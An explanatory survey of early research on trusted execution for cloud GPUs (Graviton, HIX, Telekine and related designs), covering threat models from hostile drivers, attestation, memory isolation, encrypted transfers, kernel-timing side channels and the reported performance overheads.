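# Early research on trusted execution for GPUs: Graviton, HIX and Telekine

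## Why does a CPU enclave not protect work sent to a GPU?

Graviton, HIX and Telekine are three research designs for running computations on a rented graphics processor (GPU) without trusting the rental company's software. They date from 2018 to 2020, when machine learning in fields such as medicine, finance and insurance was moving to cloud GPUs. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changes to the GPU itself. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019), the HIX paper, left the GPU unchanged and modified the CPU and the controller of the bus between the two. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) assumed a protected GPU and addressed what an observer can learn from the timing of its work. No manufacturer had built the hardware these designs require, so the teams emulated or assumed the missing parts, and their performance figures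 come from emulation or modelling.

Graviton, HIX and Telekine all address the same gap in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which use hardware to isolate a program from even the most privileged software on the machine. By the time of these papers, a cloud customer could already use a TEE to protect a program on the CPU from the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several virtual ones) and the administrator in charge of both. That protection did not cover work the program sent to a GPU.

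### What an enclave guarantees

The TEE that matters most here is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which arrived with the Skylake processors in October 2015. SGX protects an enclave, a range of memory inside one ordinary process. (AMD's SEV draws the boundary round a whole virtual machine instead.)

The operating system still manages an enclave's memory and could point any virtual address at any physical page, so the CPU keeps its own record of which physical page belongs at each enclave address. As Jang and colleagues explain, the CPU checks each new address translation against that record and refuses a mismatch. Software outside the enclave cannot read the enclave's pages. To protect against attacks on the memory bus, an encryption engine on the chip encrypts and authenticates enclave data on its way to main memory. The engine also detects when an attacker replaces current data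 with an old copy.

None of this helps a remote customer who cannot tell which program the provider has loaded. SGX addresses this problem with remote attestation. The CPU computes a cryptographic hash of the enclave's contents as it loads them. The enclave can later request a quote, a signed report containing this hash. The customer verifies the signature through Intel's service, compares the hash with the expected one, and agrees on an encryption key with the enclave before sending any secrets. This order matters because enclave code is public, so nobody can build a secret into it beforehand, as Weiser and Werner (2017) point out in *SGXIO*.

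These guarantees do not extend beyond the CPU. All communication with an external device goes through a driver in the operating system, which the SGX threat model assumes is hostile (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023, *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*). Encrypting the data first does not solve the problem, because the GPU has to compute on plaintext. It therefore needs a key and decryption code, and both have to reach it along a path that the driver controls. An ordinary GPU also cannot sign an attestation quote to prove that it is a GPU.

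### One matrix multiplication under a hostile driver

Volos and colleagues use the example of a short program for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. The program multiplies an M×N matrix A by an N×K matrix B and fetches the result, C. Suppose the program runs inside an SGX enclave and the attacker controls all other software on the machine.

The program's first CUDA call goes to the runtime, a library in the same process, which creates a context, a set of GPU resources with its own address space. The GPU driver, the privileged software that manages the device, does most of the work. It sets up a channel, a command queue that is the only way to submit work to the GPU, and writes the page tables that translate the context's virtual addresses into physical GPU memory addresses. It does this through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), which makes parts of the GPU's registers and memory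 appear as ranges of ordinary CPU addresses. Reads and writes to those addresses travel to the device over PCIe, the bus that connects the CPU to a separate GPU.

Page tables keep one GPU context out of another's memory, and the driver writes those tables. A hostile driver can create a second context for the attacker, enter the physical address of one of the victim's pages in the new page table, and launch a GPU kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) to copy the page out. The GPU's address translation works as intended throughout, but the device has nothing like the CPU's private record to check the entry against.

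Next the program asks for GPU memory to hold the three matrices, and the driver picks the pages. GPUs typically don't clear memory before reallocating it, as Jang and colleagues note, so whoever receives those pages after the program finishes may find the matrices still there.

To send matrices A and B to the GPU, the runtime places them in a buffer in ordinary host memory, outside the enclave, and queues a copy command. The GPU's copy engine then fetches the data by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU. The operating system can read both matrices in that buffer, or change a few entries of B so that the GPU multiplies the wrong numbers. It can also tamper with the IOMMU, which translates addresses for DMA, to make the copy engine read different pages.

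To start the multiplication, the runtime writes a group of commands into a command buffer, records the group's size and position in a second buffer, and updates a GPU register over MMIO. That update triggers a fetch of the group by the command processor, which takes commands from the host and passes them to the GPU's engines. The commands give the address of the kernel's code, the number of threads to launch, and the parameters, which here are the locations and dimensions of the matrices. An attacker who can edit the commands can substitute the address of a different kernel or point the right kernel at the wrong data.

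The bus is open to attack too. PCIe devices are connected in a tree under a root complex, and the operating system can rewrite the registers that decide where packets go. Hunt and colleagues warn that privileged software can reroute traffic or install a pseudo-device that eavesdrops on it. Jang and colleagues describe a cruder attack in which the operating system presents an emulated GPU, so the program sends its matrices to the attacker's software.

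When the kernel finishes, C is in GPU memory as plaintext, beside A and B. The operating system can map that memory into its own address space over MMIO and read all three. The copy back to the host goes through another exposed DMA buffer. Unless the enclave checks the arithmetic, it cannot tell the real C from one the driver made up.

Virtualization fixes none of these vulnerabilities. Some GPUs have hardware support for dividing them into virtual devices, but the hypervisor still assigns those devices to virtual machines, and Volos and colleagues assume that the attacker can control the hypervisor.

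### Ways round the driver with existing chips

Only a manufacturer can change a CPU or a GPU, and several groups looked for protection that would work with chips already on sale.

The earliest of these attempts, *PixelVault* (Vasiliadis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014), relied on the GPU to keep a web server's cryptographic keys safe even after an intruder had taken over the whole host. It starts from a trusted boot and launches a GPU kernel that never ends. The master key exists only in the GPU's registers, the other keys sit in GPU memory encrypted with the master key, and the critical code stays in the GPU's instruction cache. GPUs of the time ran a kernel to completion without interruption, so an attacker could supposedly kill PixelVault, losing the keys, but not inspect it while it ran.

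Three years later Zhu, Kim and colleagues, in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, tested the assumptions behind that claim and broke three of them:

- From CUDA 5.0 onwards, NVIDIA's debugger interface could stop a running kernel and display all its registers, even if nobody had compiled the kernel for debugging.
- Killing the kernel did not reliably destroy the master key. If the attacker had a second kernel running alongside, the debugger could still read the dead kernel's registers.
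- Certain MMIO registers flushed the instruction cache, though NVIDIA's documentation did not describe them as doing so. An attacker could overwrite the code in GPU memory, flush the cache and have the GPU load the replacement.

The debugger attack shows that PixelVault's security depended on undocumented behaviour that the manufacturer could change, since a software update was enough to make the attack possible. Zhu and colleagues concluded that separate GPUs are not an appropriate choice for a secure coprocessor. Their conclusion applies to the GPUs sold at the time, which lacked the security hardware that Graviton was designed to add.

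Weiser and Werner's design, SGXIO, trusts a small hypervisor underneath the operating system. The hypervisor reserves a device for one secure driver, and the application, in its enclave, sends that driver encrypted messages through the untrusted operating system. A security chip records what the machine booted, so an enclave can check that the right hypervisor is in place. SGXIO is intended for someone banking online at a notebook while malware tries to log the keystrokes. The design does not defend against physical attacks, because that user already has physical access to the machine. In the cloud, the provider has that access instead. Jang and colleagues add that SGXIO relies on device virtualization, which is slow for GPUs, and that Weiser and Werner did not study GPU computing. In 2023, however, Wu and colleagues applied the hypervisor approach to GPUs, using a formally verified hypervisor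 of about 3,800 lines. They measured an average overhead of 13.1% on deep learning with an existing CPU and GPU.

By contrast, *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) allows for a GPU that is arbitrarily malicious. Tramèr and Boneh observed that nearly all the work in running a trained neural network is matrix multiplication, and that checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. To check whether a matrix C returned by the GPU equals AB, where all three are n×n matrices, the enclave picks a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). Freivalds' check, as this is known, takes $3n^2$ multiplications, against $n^3$ for the textbook product. A wrong C passes with probability at most $1/|S|$, where S is the set from which the enclave draws the entries of s, and repeating the check can make this probability as small as needed.

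To hide the input, the enclave also prepares a random vector r in advance for a layer with weight matrix W and computes $u = rW$. When the real input x arrives, the enclave sends the GPU only $x + r$, which looks random. The GPU returns $(x + r)W = xW + u$, and the enclave subtracts u. The arithmetic uses integers modulo a prime, so the network's numbers must be rounded, which reduces accuracy by less than 0.5%. The enclave computes the non-linear steps between layers itself; in VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, they make up about 1.5% of the work.

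Tramèr and Boneh measured 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything inside SGX when the enclave only checked the GPU's results, and 4 to 11 times when it also hid the inputs. An unprotected GPU reaches at least 50 times, so the method still loses much of the GPU's speed. The SGX baseline was also slow, because processors then reserved only 128 MB for enclaves and programs that exceeded this limit ran slowly. The figures for hidden inputs also exclude preparation time. Each r can be used only once, and computing u takes the same multiplication that the enclave hands to the GPU, so the method suits a service whose requests come in bursts with idle time between them. The server sees the weights, so customers who need to keep their model secret can't use the method. Training, where the weights keep changing, remained an open problem.

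HETEE adds a separate computer to do the trusted part. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes a security controller with its own small operating system, GPU driver and CUDA software, housed in a tamper-resistant box with a set of unmodified GPUs. PCIe switches connect each GPU either to the ordinary server or to the controller. When an encrypted job arrives, the controller switches a GPU to its own side, resets it to wipe the last user's data, and runs the job where the server can't reach it. On a partial prototype, throughput fell by 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training. Zhu, Hou and colleagues later presented the design at a leading security conference in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2020), and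 the comparison by Wu and colleagues puts its overhead at only 2.17%. The scheme needs extra hardware in the data centre and depends on the reset clearing everything. It also leaves a job's total running time and the intervals between uploads visible.

### Three threat models

Graviton, HIX and Telekine all assume that the attacker controls the privileged software on the cloud machine. They differ in other ways that determine what protection a customer would get.

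| | Graviton | HIX | Telekine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software under the attacker's control | Drivers, operating system, hypervisor | Drivers, operating system, hypervisor | All software on the cloud machine |
| Snooping on the PCIe bus | Covered, including physical probes | Attacks by software covered; physical attacks excluded | Covered: encryption from the client to the GPU |
| GPU memory | Trusted, if on-package | Trusted; physical attacks excluded | Trusted, as part of an assumed GPU TEE |
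| Side channels | Excluded | Excluded | Timing and size of communication covered; physical side channels excluded |
| Where the application runs | In a CPU TEE, or on the customer's premises | In an SGX enclave on the cloud machine | On the client's own machine |
| Denial of service | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Denial of service was never a realistic target, since a provider can always refuse to run the job or cut the network.

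Volos and colleagues trust GPU memory that sits in the same package as the processor. A CPU's main memory sits on separate modules, and an attacker can tap the copper traces that lead to it. By 2018, server-class GPUs had their memory inside the processor's package, stacked and joined to the processor by a slice of silicon. Volos and colleagues judged it extremely difficult to open such a package and listen in, even for an attacker who has the card. Without this assumption, the GPU would have to encrypt its memory and maintain a tree of hashes over it to detect tampering, which would use a lot of memory capacity and bandwidth. The assumption does not cover cards whose memory chips sit outside the package, and Volos and colleagues exclude one known attack, in which the assembler slips a malicious chip into the stack.

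HIX works with unmodified GPUs, which have no protected region and keep their data in plaintext, so anyone who can physically reach the memory can read it. HIX encrypts bulk data on the PCIe bus, but special hardware plugged into the link could inject its own packets and command the GPU directly, however well the CPU guards the route. Jang and colleagues accept both weaknesses so that the GPU needs no changes. HIX therefore protects about as well as Graviton against a provider's hacked operating system, but much less well against a technician who can probe the hardware.

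Telekine keeps the application out of the cloud altogether because its threat model is stricter about side channels. Intel and ARM do not count side-channel attacks among those their CPU TEEs must stop, and Hunt and colleagues considered GPU applications and their libraries too large and complex to secure against such leaks on a machine the attacker controls. They therefore moved the application to the client machine, which the customer has to trust in any case.

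## How do Graviton and HIX keep a hostile operating system out of the GPU?

In the matrix example, the hostile driver could steal data because it both chose the physical pages for each program and wrote the GPU's page tables. In Graviton, the driver still chooses the pages, but the GPU's command processor writes the page tables and rejects any entry that breaks its rules. HIX leaves both tasks to the driver, but moves the driver into an enclave and changes the CPU so that no other software can reach the GPU.

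### Graviton: keys that tie a user to a GPU

The manufacturer of a Graviton GPU burns a secret endorsement key into the chip's fuses, and this key never leaves the package. At each boot, the GPU generates a new pair of attestation keys. It keeps the private key in the command processor and signs the public key with the endorsement key. The driver forwards the signed key to a certificate authority. The authority checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of genuine GPUs and issues a certificate, which a hostile driver can withhold but not forge.

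Graviton's unit of protection is the secure context, a GPU context bound to the user's key pair. Graviton's version of the CUDA runtime, which runs in the enclave with the application, supplies the public key when it opens a channel. The command processor then generates a channel key, encrypts it with the user's public key and signs a quote containing the encrypted key. The quote also gives the firmware version and shows whether debugging is on, which matters because PixelVault was broken using a debugger. After checking the certificate and the quote, the runtime decrypts the channel key.

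From then on, the runtime sends all its commands under authenticated encryption, which hides their contents and reveals any tampering. The driver still carries the commands, but each one depends on a running counter, so the command processor can detect if the driver drops, repeats or reorders them.

### Who owns each page

Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions:

| Region | Can the CPU reach it over MMIO? | Can GPU kernels and copy engines reach it? | Contents |
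|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Yes | Yes | Buffers the driver needs for synchronization and interrupts |
| Protected | No | Yes | Code, data and page tables |
| Hidden | No | No | Channel keys and ownership records |

The GPU's PCIe controller limits CPU access by comparing each address with the region boundaries. Untrusted software sets the sizes of the regions at start-up, so an attacker could make the protected region too small to use. This would deny service without exposing any data.

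Volos and colleagues define isolation through four invariants, rules that must hold for every physical page P containing a secure context's code, data or page tables:

1. Nobody can map P into a different context.
2. Nobody can unmap P without authorization from the user who holds the channel key.
3. Untrusted software on the CPU cannot reach P over MMIO.
4. The runtime or the command processor clears P before a different context receives it.

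The command processor enforces the mapping rules using an ownership table in hidden memory. The table has an 8-byte entry for every 4 KB page, recording which channel owns the page, whether the page is free, whether unmapping it requires the user's permission, and how many channels share it. A GPU with 6 GB of memory has about 1.6 million pages, so the table takes up about 12 MB, or 0.2% of the memory.

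Graviton checks a page when the driver asks to change its mapping, and leaves the translation hardware unchanged. SGX makes a comparable check whenever the CPU loads a new address translation. Volos and colleagues rejected that approach because GPUs slow down badly when translation takes longer.

Suppose page 5,000 holds part of matrix B and belongs to the victim's channel 7. The hostile driver has opened channel 9 for the attacker and sends a command to map page 5,000 into that channel's page table. The command processor finds that channel 7 owns the page. Two channels may share a page only if they belong to the same context, so the command processor compares the hashes of the public keys behind channels 7 and 9. The hashes differ, so the command fails and channel 9's page table stays unchanged.

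The driver has other moves, and Graviton has an answer to each:

- It can try to unmap page 5,000 from channel 7 first. That command needs a message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of the channel key can compute. The counter makes old tags useless.
- It can destroy channel 7 altogether. The command processor allows this without the user's permission, because the driver must be able to reclaim memory after a program crashes. But it wipes the pages and flushes the caches first, so the victim loses the job and the attacker finds nothing.
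- It can place matrix B in the unprotected region from the start and read it over MMIO. The command processor returns an authenticated summary of every allocation, however, and the runtime checks that the pages are in the protected region before using them.

The driver sends these mapping commands through a bootstrap channel. The command processor accepts no copy or compute commands from this channel, so the driver cannot use the channel to read the memory it manages.

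### Moving the matrices in and out

The runtime first copies a decryption kernel to the GPU in plaintext. The kernel is not secret, but the driver could alter it in transit. The runtime therefore has the command processor hash the memory that holds the kernel, and compares the result with a hash computed inside the enclave.

To send matrix B, the runtime encrypts it in the enclave with a fresh key and puts the ciphertext in an ordinary DMA buffer. The GPU's copy engine moves the ciphertext into protected memory. The runtime then uses the encrypted channel to launch the decryption kernel and pass it the data's address, the key and the expected authentication tag. If the tag matches, the kernel decrypts B in place. The runtime loads the application's kernels in the same way, and the result C also returns encrypted. Because the encryption is done in software, users can switch to another cipher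 without new hardware.

### Graviton's results on emulated hardware

Volos and colleagues could not reprogram the command processor in their NVIDIA GTX Titan Black. Their prototype instead translates each new command into existing commands that interrupt the host CPU, where software carries out the checks by reading and writing GPU memory over PCIe. This makes the emulated commands slower than they would be if the command processor ran them itself. However, the application and the runtime did not run inside SGX, so the results leave out any slowdown an enclave would have added.

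The main reported overheads are 17% for a neural network that classifies small images from the Cifar-10 dataset, 33% for a network that learns to compress handwritten digits from MNIST, and 26% for BlackScholes, an option-pricing program.

The 17% figure assumes that the command processor has a hardware decryption engine. Volos and colleagues modelled this engine by sending commands in plaintext and adding a delay. Without the engine, training on Cifar-10 slowed by 53% and testing by 57%, because the network launches many short kernels and each launch needs an encrypted command. Decrypting a command took 3 microseconds in the emulator's software, compared with an estimated 30 nanoseconds in hardware.

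The overhead has different sources in the other two programs. MNIST spends a larger share of its time copying data. BlackScholes runs one long kernel per batch, so encrypting commands adds little time. Its isolation overhead comes mainly from creating the secure context and loading the code. Creating a context took 253 milliseconds instead of 78, mostly because the user's key pair had to be generated.

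Securely copying 64 MB took 177 milliseconds, compared with 11 for an ordinary copy. Half of the 177 milliseconds went to decryption on the GPU, which had no instructions for the AES cipher.

Graviton also prevents the driver from moving a secure context's pages to close gaps between them, so protected memory may become fragmented. Volos and colleagues deferred support for computation across several GPUs and for on-demand paging, in which the GPU fetches data from host memory as it needs it.

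Graviton needs no TEE on the CPU only if the application runs on the customer's own premises. On a cloud machine, the private key and the plaintext need a safe place outside the GPU. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes Graviton as needing no CPU TEE, which is true only in the on-premises case. Volos and colleagues named removing the dependency on a CPU TEE as future work. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) later reported a design without one, implemented in a real Graphcore AI accelerator.

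### HIX: a driver inside an enclave

Every MMIO access from software to a GPU passes through the CPU's address translation and then the PCIe root complex. HIX adds checks at both points, so the GPU needs no change.

HIX runs the part of the driver that controls the GPU in a GPU enclave, an SGX enclave with sole access to the device. The operating system keeps only helper tasks, such as assigning virtual addresses. Two new CPU instructions set this up. EGCREATE takes the GPU's position on the bus, confirms that a physical device is there and that no other enclave owns it, and records the new owner. EGADD registers the GPU's MMIO pages, pairing each physical address with the virtual address at which the enclave will use it. The CPU stores these records in SGX's protected memory, which no software can read or change.

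The operating system still controls the CPU's page tables, so the CPU has to check them. HIX does this in the page-table walker, the circuit that looks up an address translation when the CPU has no cached copy. Before the walker accepts a translation for the GPU's MMIO region, it checks that the running process is the enclave that owns the GPU, that the virtual address is the one the enclave requested, and that the virtual and physical addresses both match the registered pair. The operating system therefore cannot map the GPU's registers for itself or redirect the enclave's writes to ordinary memory.

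Privileged software can misdirect packets even when their addresses are correct. Jang and colleagues give the example of swapping the address ranges of the GPU and an untrusted device, so that packets meant for one arrive at the other. EGCREATE prevents this by making the root complex discard any later request to change the registers that route packets to the GPU. The CPU also includes those register values in the GPU enclave's attestation measurement, which reveals whether someone altered the route before EGCREATE ran. The enclave then checks the GPU's BIOS and resets the device to remove any code left on it.

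SGX does not let devices copy data directly into or out of an enclave, so bulk data has to pass through ordinary shared memory. The user's enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU agree on one shared key. The user's enclave encrypts matrix B with this key and places it in the shared memory. The GPU then copies the ciphertext directly into its own memory on the GPU enclave's command, and a GPU kernel decrypts it there. Because all three share the key, the GPU enclave does not have to decrypt the matrix and encrypt it again. The GPU enclave writes commands over MMIO, and access checks rather than encryption protect them.

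An operating system can kill any process, including the GPU enclave, while plaintext matrices are still in GPU memory. If ownership ended with the process, the attacker could start a new GPU enclave and read them. HIX therefore keeps the GPU registered to the dead enclave, and no software can use the device until the machine is cold-booted, which clears both the GPU's memory and the ownership records. This means an attacker can put the GPU out of service by killing the enclave. The design allows this because availability is not one of its guarantees. In an orderly shutdown, the enclave wipes the data and releases the GPU.

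### HIX's results and the cost of moving data

Jang and colleagues emulated the new CPU and root complex with KVM and QEMU, two open-source virtualization programs, and connected the virtual machine to a real NVIDIA GTX 580. They adapted Gdev, an open-source CUDA platform, for the driver and used its unprotected version as the baseline.

Nine programs from the Rodinia benchmark suite ran 26.8% slower on average under HIX than without protection. That average weights each program equally and includes four that ran faster under HIX, mainly because the prototype's start-up step was quicker. Hotspot, which ran for only a fifth of a second, took about half as long under HIX. The five programs that ran slower did so by about 71% on average, which is probably a better estimate of the slowdown for work that moves a lot of data.

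The slowdown depends on how much a program computes for each byte it transfers. Pathfinder sent 256 MB to the GPU and finished in a quarter of a second without protection, but took 154% longer under HIX. Gaussian Elimination moved 64 MB and ran for about two and a half seconds, and HIX barely changed its running time.

Jang and colleagues also added and multiplied matrices of 11,264×11,264 entries. Both operations transfer 1,452 MB, and HIX made each take 2.8 to 2.9 seconds longer. This was a 6.34% slowdown for multiplication, which took 45 seconds unprotected, but it more than doubled the running time of addition, which took only 2.1 seconds unprotected.

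HIX's overhead was higher when users shared the GPU. It was 45.2% slower than unprotected Gdev with two users and 39.7% slower with four, comparing the two systems at the same number of users. Each user's encryption kernels competed for the GPU, which could run only one context at a time and had to keep switching between contexts.

HIX rules out direct transfers between GPUs, and its prototype does not support on-demand paging. The routing freeze also blocks a standard PCIe query for the size of a device's memory region, because the query starts by writing to a frozen register. Jang and colleagues suggest making an exception for this query.

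HIX's 26.8% overhead and Graviton's 17% to 33% do not show which design is faster, because the two teams used different GPUs, programs and emulators, and Graviton's figures exclude the overhead of SGX.

### What each design leaves unchanged

Graviton needs no new CPU and doesn't change the GPU's cores, address translation or memory controller. According to Volos and colleagues, it adds the endorsement key, circuits for signing and encryption, the block on MMIO access and the new commands. Hunt and colleagues thought that most of this could be a firmware update, because modern GPU firmware runs on a programmable processor, but Volos and colleagues called the command processor unprogrammable. They may disagree because NVIDIA can program that processor and outside researchers can't. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that Graviton never got beyond emulation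 because NVIDIA's GPUs are closed.

HIX works with existing GPUs and could extend to other PCIe accelerators, but it needs a new CPU. Hunt and colleagues describe the additions to the CPU as a second copy of SGX's memory-protection hardware, dedicated to MMIO. Unlike Graviton, HIX also has to trust the driver. Wu and colleagues say that driver has between 39,000 and 2 million lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw. They add that moving a driver out of the operating system may be impossible when its code is proprietary, as NVIDIA's was. Jang and colleagues avoided that problem by using Gdev, and chose the GTX 580 because Gdev supported it.

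HIX leaves the GPU unmodified, so physical attacks remain possible. Graviton depends on memory inside the GPU's package. Yuan (2021) objected that many commercial GPUs still used separate GDDR memory chips, which are accessible enough that technicians routinely replace faulty ones. Yuan also warned that Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, could alter even stacked memory.

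In *Common Counters*, a study that shares an author with HIX, Na, Lee and colleagues examined how much encrypting GPU memory would slow programs. Standard methods keep a counter for each small block of memory and update it on every write, so that identical data never encrypts the same way twice. In simulation, one such method cut the performance of the most memory-intensive programs by 45% to 78%, largely because the GPU had to keep fetching counters. But GPU programs tend to write whole arrays the same number of times, so many blocks can share one counter. With shared counters, the average slowdown fell to 2.9%. Encrypting memory this way would extend Graviton's protection to cards with GDDR memory, but it would require the changes to the memory system that Volos and colleagues had set out to avoid.

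## What does timing reveal about encrypted GPU work, and how does Telekine hide it?

Graviton and HIX encrypt data on its way to the GPU, but the operating system can still see when each GPU kernel finishes, because the GPU sends the CPU an interrupt. Hunt and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn from those times alone. They ran ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes. They then trained a classifier to guess each photograph's class from the durations of the GPU kernels. The classifier was right 78% of the time with two possible classes, 55% with three and 42% with four, compared with 50%, 33% and 25% for random guessing.

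### How kernel durations give an image away

ResNet50 processes an image in layers, and the GPU runs roughly one kernel per layer. Some layers detect particular features of the image. According to Hunt and colleagues, the presence or absence of a feature changes how long a layer takes, so the list of durations roughly describes the image. Adding the durations together destroys most of that information. A classifier given only the total running time did little better than guessing.

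The attacker only needs to run other labelled images through the network and record the durations, without the victim's training data or access to the GPU's memory or timers. The attack weakens as the number of possible classes grows. With 30 classes, its accuracy was only about 6%, though this was still 1.9 times better than guessing.

Services often process images in batches, so an attacker can time only the batch as a whole. Batching turned out to help the attacker. Hunt and colleagues made batches of 32 images from four classes and used the classifier to predict the main class in each. It was right 65% of the time when all 32 images came from one class, compared with 42% for single images. Larger batches amplify timing differences because they involve more arithmetic, and they also average out unusual images. Accuracy fell to 50% when four-fifths of the batch came from the main class,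 and to 29% when only a quarter did, which is close to guessing, as expected when no class has a clear majority.

The suspected cause is arithmetic that takes longer for some values than others, probably because the GPU handles multiplication by zero differently. To test this, Hunt and colleagues repeated the attack on a network with random weights and on one with all-zero weights. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing on the all-zero network, where every product is zero whatever the image shows. The random network leaked more than the trained one. These results suggest that the timing depends on the values, but they don't show that zeros in particular are the cause. The trained network had no zero weights, so any multiplications by zero in it must have come from the data passing between layers.

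All of these results come from AMD GPUs. In preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs, the attack was much less powerful. However, in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) reported a related effect on NVIDIA's recent B300, where the time a matrix multiplication takes depends on the values in the matrices. They were trying to speed up language model training and did not attempt an attack, so it remains unclear how much an observer could learn from the effect.

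### Moving the application out of the cloud

Better encryption would not stop this leak, because the attacker never reads the data. Interrupts are only one of several clues. The operating system can tell a kernel launch from a data copy because the first uses MMIO and the second uses DMA. It can also see the size of each message, and the sequence of calls a program makes may depend on the secret data.

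Telekine runs the application and its GPU library on the customer's own machine, which needs no GPU. A library called libTelekine intercepts the application's GPU calls and sends them over the internet to a relay, a process on the cloud machine that passes them to the GPU. Engineers already used this technique, called API remoting, to share GPUs among several machines. Telekine treats the relay as part of the network. LibTelekine and the GPU communicate over an encrypted channel like Graviton's, so the relay can delay messages but cannot read them or tamper with them unnoticed.

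Hunt and colleagues decided against running the application in a CPU enclave beside the GPU because the enclave has side channels of its own, although this would be much faster than using a machine in another city. A programmer can sometimes rewrite an application so that its timing and memory accesses no longer depend on secrets, but this is difficult and requires the source code. The rewritten application can also be slow. Opaque, a data-analytics system built this way, runs 1.6 to 46 times slower than an unprotected one. If a future CPU enclave closes its side channels, Telekine could run the application there and avoid the long network connection.

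### Data-oblivious streams

Programs send work to a GPU through streams, which are queues whose commands run in order. If a program queues a kernel and then a copy of its result, the copy has to wait for the kernel. The operating system can therefore detect when the kernel finished by watching for the DMA transfer, even if the GPU sends no interrupt. Telekine replaces each stream with a data-oblivious stream, whose observable behaviour does not depend on the secret data.

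LibTelekine first reduces all GPU calls to kernel launches and memory copies, then puts launches and copies on separate GPU streams. The transfer stream never waits for the launch stream, so a slow kernel does not delay the next copy. Copies to and from the GPU have separate queues, because an observer can tell the direction of a transfer anyway.

LibTelekine makes all commands of one type the same size. It pads each launch to 320 bytes and splits or pads copies into 1 MB blocks. Otherwise, the size or duration of a transfer could reveal something about the data. Gu and colleagues later found that transfer duration varies with size on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

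LibTelekine then sends commands in fixed time slots. If the program has nothing to send in a slot, libTelekine sends a dummy command, either a kernel launch that does nothing or a copy of meaningless data. If the program has more to send than fits in a slot, the rest waits for later slots.

Separating launches from copies means a kernel could start before its input arrives. Telekine restores the correct order with tagged buffers, which are blocks of GPU memory with a slot for a number, the tag. The kernel that fills a buffer writes the tag last, so the right tag shows that the data is complete.

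Consider a program that copies matrix B to the GPU, multiplies it by a matrix A that is already there, and copies the product C back:

1. The program asks to copy B. LibTelekine picks a tagged buffer and a tag, say 41, and queues a small kernel on the launch stream that keeps checking the buffer until 41 appears. It also encrypts B on the customer's machine and sends the ciphertext to unprotected GPU memory in the next available slots. A kernel on the transfer stream decrypts B into the tagged buffer and writes 41. The waiting kernel then copies B to the address the program asked for.
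2. The program launches the multiplication. This kernel is behind the waiting kernel on the launch stream, so it can start only once B is in place. The operating system cannot tell when that happens.
3. The program asks for C. LibTelekine queues a kernel behind the multiplication that will copy C into a second tagged buffer and write a new tag, 42. The GPU does not announce when this is done. Instead, the transfer stream encrypts whatever the buffer holds at each scheduled slot and sends it to the customer's machine. LibTelekine decrypts the copy and looks for 42. If the tag is missing, it discards the copy and tries again in the next slot.

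The discarded copies use no extra bandwidth, because libTelekine would otherwise have filled those slots with dummies. When a program needs to wait for all its outstanding work, libTelekine uses a similar method. It adds kernels that increase a counter in GPU memory as the work progresses, copies the counter back at regular intervals, and lets the program continue once the counter is high enough.

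The schedule determines how much bandwidth the customer needs. For MXNet, the machine-learning library in most of the tests, the prototype copies 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds. This requires

$$\frac{2 \times 8\ \text{Mb}}{0.030\ \text{s}} \approx 533\ \text{Mb/s}.$$

It also launches 512 kernels every 15 milliseconds, which adds

$$\frac{512 \times 320 \times 8\ \text{bits}}{0.015\ \text{s}} \approx 87\ \text{Mb/s}.$$

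Hunt and colleagues list only the 533 Mb/s for copies. With launches included, the customer's machine uploads about 354 Mb/s and downloads about 267 Mb/s. This traffic continues for as long as the program runs, whether or not there is real work to send, and totals roughly 280 GB an hour.

### What Telekine needs from the GPU

Encrypted commands and isolated memory, as in Graviton, are not enough for Telekine. The GPU must also meet four further requirements:

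- **Hidden completions.** The GPU must not send an interrupt when a kernel finishes. The customer's machine learns this from the tagged buffers instead.
- **No-op launches.** The GPU must accept launch commands that do nothing, so that libTelekine can fill empty slots.
- **Steady command consumption.** The GPU must take commands from its queue at a fixed rate, however long the current kernel runs. If it waited for each kernel to finish, the queue would fill up during long kernels. An attacker could detect this by watching how often the encrypted contents of the queue change. The GPU therefore has to discard the no-ops and store the real commands internally until it can run them. LibTelekine can hold back real launches and send no-ops in their place to keep this internal store from overflowing.
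- **No side channels between tenants.** One customer's kernels must not be able to measure another's through shared hardware. The simplest solution is to let only one customer use the GPU at a time.

The GPU should also block access to its performance counters. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* reports that NVIDIA's H100 disables them in confidential mode.

Hunt and colleagues thought the additional requirements would be easier to meet than the basic functions of a GPU TEE, but they assumed a GPU that met them and did not build one. Their prototype used ordinary AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 cards, which have no TEE. They chose AMD because Telekine has to divide the GPU software between two machines, and AMD's is open source. The relay decrypted launch commands on the CPU to model the overhead of a GPU decrypting them itself. The results below therefore measure the overhead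 of remote operation, encryption and the fixed schedule. They do not show whether a real GPU could hide its kernel times.

### The cost of a fixed schedule

Most of the tests used a simulated network with a bandwidth of 1 Gb/s and a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds. In the simplest test, a program sent 16 MB to the GPU, computed for a set time and fetched 16 MB back. Data moved at 1 MB every 30 milliseconds, so each transfer took 0.48 seconds and the two together added almost a second, however short the computation was. The program ran nearly eight times slower than without protection when the computation took 0.14 seconds, but only 22% slower when it took 4.4 seconds.

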